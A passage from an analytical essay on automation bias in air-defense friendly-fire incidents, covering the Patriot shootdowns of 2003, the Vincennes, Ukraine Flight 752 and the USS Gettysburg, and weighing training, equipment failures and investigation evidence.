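Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions the Army made long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower and more crowded airspace, where mistaken identifications were much more likely. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley worked on studies in the late 1970s and early 1980s that suggested the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

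Hawley calls the underlying problem "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without due regard for the effect on human performance. Patriot operators had to handle whatever the computer could not, but the designers paid little attention to what that would be, whether people could do it or how to train them for it. Developers did not fully fix the misclassifications that testers had found, and information about them did not reach operator training.

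The Army's training and staffing made this worse. Its own board of inquiry criticized "rote drills" that replaced practice in judgment, and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Units also put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concludes that the crews misused the automation by trusting it more than it deserved, but that the Army had taught them to.

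Hawley's team began work in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, Texas, where the Army trained its air defenders. Over a summer and fall, they read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people in the Fort Bliss area, and watched Patriot crews train and operate. These are good ways to learn how an army prepares its crews, but they are weaker evidence of what two particular crews looked at and thought, since Hawley does not say that the team interviewed either crew.

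Vane also wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where the incidents were almost inevitable, and did not ask for another detailed examination of them. He had already described the problem as a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley had his own expectations, because he had warned of such accidents in an unpublished paper in 1992. It counts in his favor that the warning came true, but a team whose client and leader both start with an explanation will tend to find evidence for it, especially when it is free to leave the details of the incidents aside.

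Other investigators reached similar conclusions. The British board found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and Hawley quotes a nearly identical description of Patriot's organizational culture. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. These three findings are not independent, because the British and American investigators had shared information and the Defense Science Board had heard briefings from Army and Air Force investigators. The agreement is still good evidence about the training, since the Army had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failings.

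There is also some evidence against "absolute" trust. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, spent part of the war with a Patriot battery. His investigation for CBS-11 News (2004) found that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. His account in the AI Incident Database describes operators wondering whether a track was real or a computer error. He also recalls a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!" This is one reporter's recollection, but it suggests that crews saw other false tracks and held their fire.

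### Two errors among how many?

Two of the eleven Patriot engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Hawley and the Army rightly treated this rate as unacceptable, but it does not measure how often crews followed wrong labels. To calculate that, we would need the total number of wrong labels, including those on which nobody fired. If the crews saw four, they acted on half of them, close to the rate at which Skitka's students followed wrong directives, but if they saw 40, they acted on 5%.

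The 18% also depends heavily on how few enemy missiles there were. The Defense Science Board counts nine ballistic missile engagements amid about 41,000 coalition flights. Suppose the computer recognized all nine missiles and mislabeled one friendly flight in 4,600 as a missile. It would have produced about nine false missile labels, so about half its missile labels would have been wrong, even though it was right about more than 99.9% of friendly flights. A crew that judged the system by its overall accuracy would trust any particular missile label far too much.

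Patriot's designers had built it for heavy missile attacks, in which most such labels would have been right. Habitually trusting them was much more dangerous when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The Board makes the same point, calling the largely automatic operating protocol a poor match for the conditions of the war.

### Faulty rules and missing radios

The two incidents had causes unrelated to how people treat automation. The British board concluded that a working encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's loss. It thought that a Patriot crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize the aircraft as friendly. It also blamed the rules of engagement, which did not prevent a crew from firing in self-defense on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. Aircraft routes that took account of the Patriot batteries might have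 kept the Tornado out of danger.

The Defense Science Board also puts equipment first. Encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that US air defenses shared information much less well than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. An isolated crew would have lacked that information even if it had been more vigilant.

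These explanations mostly account for why the label was wrong and why the crew had little to check it against, while training and doctrine account for why the crew acted on it so readily. An investigator can accept all of them, because the Tornado might have survived if any one of several things had gone right. But the faulty IFF, the missing codes and the missing communications equipment do weaken the case for automation bias, because they deprived the crew of information it supposedly ignored.

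In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to military accidents. Hawley describes such a flaw in the Pentagon's usual procedure, which he calls an "irreversible waterfall". Officials fix detailed requirements at the start, and developers then proceed through design, testing and fielding. Most of the serious evaluation comes just before formal reviews, when the system is almost finished. By then there is rarely time or money to redesign it, so operators have to work with whatever problems remain.

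This argument explains why the Army could take Patriot to war with classification rules meant for almost any enemy rather than for Iraq. It does not explain why crews followed the labels those rules produced, and a well-run software program could still produce a system that people trust too much. The argument is useful in practice because officials can correct a classification rule for all batteries at once, whereas the Army has to train each new crew to doubt the labels.

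### Is it a bias to follow orders with a minute to act?

The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because it met the system's criteria, and the aircraft had not answered an IFF query. The rules permitted the Patriot crew to fire, and they had been trained to fire early. Given what they knew, launching was probably reasonable. If the missile had been real and they had waited, they might have lost their radar and some of their soldiers.

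The term automation bias fits this case poorly because the crew lacked most of the useful information. The crew relied on the aid because the Army had left it with little else, whereas Skitka's students had reliable gauges in front of them. The tactical director's case is harder to judge. If there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor, the director may have missed something important, but the published accounts do not specify what.

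The Army's leaders fit the definition better than the crews do. They had years, rather than seconds, to consider the evidence that Patriot made errors. Their own operational tests had shown that it misclassified tracks, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses from the 1991 war. Because the system appeared successful, they still relied on its automatic mode and taught crews to trust it, a decision that affected every crew. The laboratory's explanation, that a person's attention wanders, does not transfer directly to an institution.

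Warning operators about automation bias would not have been enough in 2003, because a crew that had learned to doubt the anti-radiation missile symbol would still have needed IFF codes, a link to its battalion and permission to wait.

### Different armies, different crews

Experiments rarely vary what an organization teaches people to believe about their equipment. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, whereas Patriot crews had learned to trust the system without question. Crews in such an organization may therefore follow a label more readily than laboratory findings suggest, even if they are no more prone to bias than anyone else.

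Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They found that the services had adopted different policies toward similarly automated weapons. The Army leaned toward letting the system act, while the Navy put more weight on commanders' judgment. On this view, how likely an operator is to follow a wrong label depends partly on the operator's service.

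The comparison cannot show how much policy matters, because the ships also differ from the batteries in crew size and sources of information, and the *Vincennes*, which shot down the Iranian airliner, was an Aegis cruiser. The Navy reconsidered its training after that shootdown. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, report that more than ten years of Navy research led to the conclusions that Aegis operators needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations and that ships had to train whole teams as well as individuals.

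Hawley and his colleagues also compared how long US and Israeli crews took to qualify on the same weapon, the Patriot. They included US air traffic controllers, who do a similar job.

| Position | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
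| US controller of long-distance air traffic | 28 to 40 months |

The difference is large, even though the US figures are estimates from conversations with experts and the Israeli figure includes time spent in a unit in more junior positions. More than half of the US assistant's 19-week course covered maintenance, while Israeli officers and assistants trained only for the air battle. Israeli operators also had to pass regular practical exams and lost their place on alert duty if they failed.

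Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israelis had found the right length of training, and they give no figures for mistaken engagements by Israeli crews. Their comparison shows that the Army had a choice about how long to train its crews, but not how many aircraft a different choice would have saved. Longer training might help most with the problem faced by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, which was to recognize that a track did not behave like the missile the system had labeled it as. It would help less with a false track that had a convincing height and speed.

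After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. This prevented another mistaken launch, but it also left Patriot almost unable to stop a ballistic missile in time. The coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them. The Army later accepted that the system is not always right and began teaching crews how to query its classifications. In 2017, Hawley wrote that training was still not much longer and that crews did not stay in their positions long enough to become fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 continued to occur in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

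## Do other mistaken shootdowns by air defenses match the laboratory findings?

In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer reported a missile that did not exist. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner even though the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner's height and course correctly. The crew's error was not automation bias, because they misread a correct display. Two more recent cases are harder to classify. In Iran in 2020, a crew misaligned its own missile system, and in the Red Sea in 2024, a cruiser's crew did not know that its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment was faulty.

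### The airliner the *Vincennes* mistook for a fighter

At 10:17 a.m. on July 3, 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* compares the ship's data tapes with what its crew believed. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily on a nearly constant course and sending transponder replies in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But people in the combat information center reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, on a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

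The crew concluded that the aircraft was flying at a fighter's speed and descending, possibly to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The captain ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles from the ship and killed all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, found in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that the crew had misread accurate data under stress. His findings contradicted what Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told the public soon after the shootdown. The table is based on the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

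| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Path | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Crowe's account resembled what the crew had believed. Without the tapes, investigators might have had little evidence beyond what the crew believed, and they could have mistaken the shootdown for a reasonable response to a diving aircraft.

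Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed and course correctly and recorded its transponder code, but it did not label the aircraft an airliner. The crew had to decide what kind of aircraft it was. The tapes therefore do not support the recent claim that Aegis had "correctly identified" an airliner, which would imply that the crew overruled the system and showed algorithm aversion.

### Scenario fulfillment

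Fogarty's explanation was scenario fulfillment. The ship was already in a fight, and its crew had reason to expect Iranian aircraft to join in. The report of an F-14 matched that expectation, and people then interpreted later information to fit the report. An operator who expects an attack may see an altitude reading of 10,000 feet, wrongly remember the previous reading as higher, and report that the aircraft is descending. Colleagues then treat that report as new evidence, although it came from the expectation they already shared.

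Skitka's students believed a computer that was wrong, whereas the *Vincennes* crew seems to have misread a correct display because of what they already believed. The two errors can be hard to tell apart afterward, because in both cases a nearby instrument showed the correct information. They may also distort memory in similar ways, as when Manzey's students remembered a normal nitrogen flow that they had never seen. But they need different remedies. Teaching a crew to doubt its computer helps when the computer gives a wrong label, but it might have done harm on the *Vincennes*, where the computer's numbers were the best evidence that the aircraft was climbing.

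The Mode II report comes closest to automation bias. One explanation is that an operator had left the IFF equipment querying the area around the airfield, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground while the airliner flew on. The equipment would then have worked as designed but misled its user with a genuine reply from the wrong aircraft. A new query aimed at the airliner could have exposed the mistake.

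The crew had several minutes to do this. In that time, the crew of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned to other matters seconds before the *Vincennes* fired. The data were therefore good enough for a correct judgment, but the *Sides* was not in the gunfight, so its crew's judgment doesn't show what the *Vincennes* crew could have managed under fire.

*Machine Failing* blames software development for both this accident and the Patriot shootdowns. That argument is compatible with scenario fulfillment. If a screen shows height only as a number, an operator has to remember the previous number to tell whether an aircraft is climbing, and expectations can easily distort that memory. The decision aid the Navy later tested drew height as a line over time, so officers could see a climb directly.

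### A missile unit facing the wrong way

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on January 8, 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq. Iranian air defense crews were expecting retaliation. A Revolutionary Guard unit fired two missiles at the airliner from a Tor, a short-range missile system, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the plane.

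In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's aviation investigators found that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by 105 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran's main airport therefore seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination center, but the message did not get through. The operator then fired, although the unit's procedures did not allow an operator to fire without reaching the center.

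This is closer to a commission error than the *Vincennes* case, because the system gave a false direction and the operator acted on it. But the crew had caused the fault, and the operator could not correct for it without knowing about it. The other readings were still usable, because rotating a radar picture changes an aircraft's bearing and course but not its height, its speed or whether it is climbing. A Guard commander said the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile, but a steady climb to several thousand feet would be unusual for one. The published findings do not establish whether the operator discounted the height or never checked it.

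A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government published its analysis in June 2021. The team concluded that the operator had probably decided alone, and found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. It put most of the responsibility on Iranian civilian and military authorities, who had kept the airspace open and managed the risk badly. The team also complained that Iran had left basic questions unanswered, including how the misalignment happened and why the operator broke the rules. It could not answer these questions itself because it had no access to the missile unit or its crew.

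The requirement to get permission could have saved the aircraft even with the radar misaligned, because it did not depend on the operator noticing anything wrong with the display. But the operator still had to obey it, and because the message failed, there was no one to object to the crew's decision.

### Two jets returning to their carrier

On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two F/A-18 jets from the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The cruiser was in charge of air defense for the carrier's strike group, which was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces in the Red Sea. The Navy released a redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025. Press accounts quote enough of it to make this the most useful of the three cases, but not enough to reconstruct what each operator saw.

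The jets' carrier had launched its first strikes on the Houthis that evening. According to Air Force Times, the Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned more of the strike aircraft to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The change surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. As aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

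The cruiser's crew fired the first missile at 11:25 p.m. Universal Time. The two men in the first jet watched it climb, assumed it was chasing a drone, then saw it turn toward them and ejected. About a minute later, the crew fired at a second jet, whose pilot tried to outrun the missile. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him, and nobody died in either attack. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

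Several systems that could have identified the jets were working badly. Link 16 had suffered outages for weeks, and that evening it was down for about three hours, until shortly after 9 p.m. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' finding that the IFF equipment sometimes displayed old replies, failed to show replies in the encrypted Mode 5, or failed to match replies to the tracks that the ship shared with other units. A helicopter landing had also forced the crew to reduce the cruiser's main radar coverage until shortly before the engagements. The Navy's radar aircraft overhead had a radar fault too.

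The watch in the combat information center changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

### When a blank display counts as evidence

According to the published account, nobody on the *Gettysburg* followed a wrong "hostile" label from the computer. The label "unknown" accurately described what the equipment could establish. The mistake was in what people inferred from the missing signs of a friendly aircraft, and that inference depends heavily on whether they think the equipment works.

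Suppose that a missile never produces a friendly reply, and that IFF and Link 16 fail independently. Then, when neither system marks a track as friendly,

odds that it is a missile = earlier odds / (share of friendly jets that IFF misses × share that Link 16 misses)

Suppose the crew gives the track a 10% chance of being a missile. If each system misses only 2% of friendly jets, the blank display raises that chance to 99.6%. If each misses 60%, the same display raises it only to 24%. These invented numbers show how a crew could reason well from what it saw and still be badly wrong because it overestimated how reliably its equipment identified friendly jets.

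Investigators, quoted by Air Force Times, attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This closely resembles the omission errors seen in the laboratory. The students in Skitka's experiment assumed that no gauge needed attention when the aid gave no alert. The *Gettysburg*'s watch apparently took the lack of a friendly reply to mean that the aircraft was not friendly, and failed to notice a fault that the equipment had not flagged.

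Even a 24% chance of an incoming missile might justify firing, so the case for automation bias depends on whether the crew could have checked first. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that watchstanders across the strike group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators also found "multiple data points" that should have shown that the jets were friendly.

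Scenario fulfillment probably contributed as well. The cruiser had been fending off real missiles and drones, and people aboard thought the friendly aircraft had already landed. A crew that is sure of this has little reason to ask whether its IFF works, since it expects no friendly aircraft to reply. The published parts of the investigation do not show whether the crew concluded that the jets had landed because it trusted the equipment, or never questioned the equipment because it believed the jets had landed.

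After weeks of faults, the crew had reason to be wary of a missing reply, and several watchstanders told investigators that the IFF failed often. But a watchstander could know this without knowing that the system was failing at that moment. Intermittent faults are especially deceptive because equipment that worked an hour ago seems to have recovered. In Manzey's experiment, the people who became more careful were those who had seen the failure themselves. On a ship, a new watch learns about the latest failure only if the previous watch passes it on, and according to TWZ, the *Gettysburg*'s faults were not properly reported up the chain of command.

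### Seven days out of 45

The plan for when and how the jets would return was one source of evidence that did not depend on radio or radar. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes investigators as finding that members of the watch did not understand this plan, the timing of the strikes or the likely Houthi response. The *Gettysburg* had taken no part in planning the strikes, and the air wing never circulated its air defense briefing to every unit.

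The *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown and had rejoined it in the Red Sea about three days earlier. Before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they had never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. Skitka's students always had their gauges to check, but the Navy had let some of the *Gettysburg* crew's independent sources of evidence lapse long before the watch began.

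The investigators also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", or firm challenges from colleagues. At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had treated as a cruise missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the group's battle watch captain did not give the order to hold fire until almost five minutes later.

That delay mattered less to the two jets than it might seem, because the first missile was already in the air and the second followed about a minute later. Only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second launch, though the investigators thought the admiral in command should have stopped it. Questioning the identification earlier, when the tracks were still unknown and nobody had fired, would have given a better chance of saving both aircraft.

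### The Navy's report and the press summaries

The Navy's short summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: a lack of integrated training, of forceful backup on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group. It does not mention IFF or Link 16, although the investigators, as quoted by TWZ, included the "deficient condition" of those systems among the circumstances of the captain's decision.

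The claim that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology is a reporter's paraphrase in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. According to the article, the shootdown report was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released that day. The paraphrase may only restate the quoted phrase about false belief, so the two should not count as separate findings.

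| Claim about the *Gettysburg* | Where it comes from | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| "Expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 worked | Air Force Times, quoting investigators | Best evidence of misplaced trust |
| Enough information and time to prevent the shootdown | Task & Purpose, quoting investigators | A judgment they made afterward, about the whole strike group |
| Too little training, backup and cohesion | The Navy's summary | Sound, but leaves out the equipment |
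| Over-reliance on the ship's technology | Breaking Defense's paraphrase | Probably fair, but adds little to the first row |
| No mechanical failures contributed | The Aviationist's paraphrase | Conflicts with the investigators' words and with the rest of the article |

The last claim may reflect a narrow idea of failure. *Machine Failing* points out that when inquiries blame a crew because the software worked perfectly, "worked perfectly" means only that the software met its technical requirements. Navy officials told reporters that they had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and that the IFF problem also affected other ships.

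The *Gettysburg* shootdown meets the conditions for automation bias better than those by the *Vincennes* or the Iranian missile unit. The equipment failed, contrary information existed, and people trusted the equipment instead of checking. It is unclear how much of that information reached the captain. The investigators describe him as having "low situational awareness" and say his team could not help him regain awareness. If another operator had the evidence and did not report it, the captain's error was partly a failure of communication.

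### Who shot down the F-15s?

On March 1, 2026, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected and survived. The losses were first blamed on Kuwait's ground-based air defenses. Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot the jets down by mistake with three missiles, citing three people familiar with the investigation's early findings. The Greek news site Zougla, which relayed the report, added that Reuters could not confirm it independently.

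If the later account is right, it would be a mistake to classify the incident as another failure of an air-defense battery, because the people, equipment and task were different. A fighter pilot also relies on radar and may have IFF equipment, so automation could still have played a part. But a pilot alone in a cockpit works under different conditions from a crew around a shared display, and early findings from unnamed sources do not show what this pilot saw. Until investigators publish evidence on that, the case should not count for or against automation bias.

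### What the files leave out

Even a complete and candid investigation starts from a shootdown, so it leaves out the wrong labels that did not lead to one. Suppose investigators study ten mistaken shootdowns and find that the crew had not checked the computer's label in eight of them. Those ten cases can't show whether checking prevents shootdowns, because that also depends on how many wrong labels crews checked overall. Suppose there were 200 wrong labels in all. If crews failed to check 40 of them, those 40 led to eight shootdowns, a rate of 20%, while the 160 they checked led to two, or about 1%. Checking would then look very effective. If crews instead failed to check 160 and checked 40, the rate would be 5% in both groups, and checking would have made no difference.

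TWZ quotes a Navy official as saying that more than 30 warships took part in sustained combat in the Red Sea campaign and that the IFF problem was "across the board". If so, other crews probably met unidentified friendly aircraft and held their fire. They may have checked more carefully, known the return plan, or never faced the same combination of faults. We lack a count of those encounters, which would be more useful for studying automation bias than another account of the one that ended in a shootdown.

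Luck also affects which errors get attention. In February 2024, a German warship mistakenly fired at a US drone over the Red Sea, but a technical malfunction kept its missiles from reaching the target, according to a Business Insider article reposted by the Brazilian site Ubiratã Online. The crew's decision may have been no better than the *Gettysburg*'s, but the incident became a minor item in reports about another ship.

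Hindsight may also have influenced the *Gettysburg* inquiry, which found the captain's decision wrong given the "totality of information available" to him. Investigators assembled that information over months, knowing that both tracks were friendly, while the captain had minutes and dozens of other things to attend to. A fairer test would give the same displays and radio calls to other captains who did not know the outcome, mixed with cases in which the unknown track really was a missile. If most of them also fired, the decision would look less like an individual lapse.

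Armed forces investigate themselves, and their findings can affect careers, weapons programs and relations with other countries. Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the *Vincennes* disaster would discredit Aegis, until leaks from the inquiry put the blame on the crew. The tapes suggest that the leaked account was largely right, even though it suited the Navy. But the Pentagon also withdrew an administrative censure arising from the inquiry, so it ended up defending both the system and its sailors. The Navy also initially blamed the crew of the destroyer *John S. McCain* for its fatal collision in 2017, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

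A navy can also misuse the idea of automation bias by putting the burden on sailors to trust their equipment less, when it may be cheaper and more reliable to repair the IFF or make its faults obvious on the display. In the *Gettysburg* investigation, however, the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk of the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".
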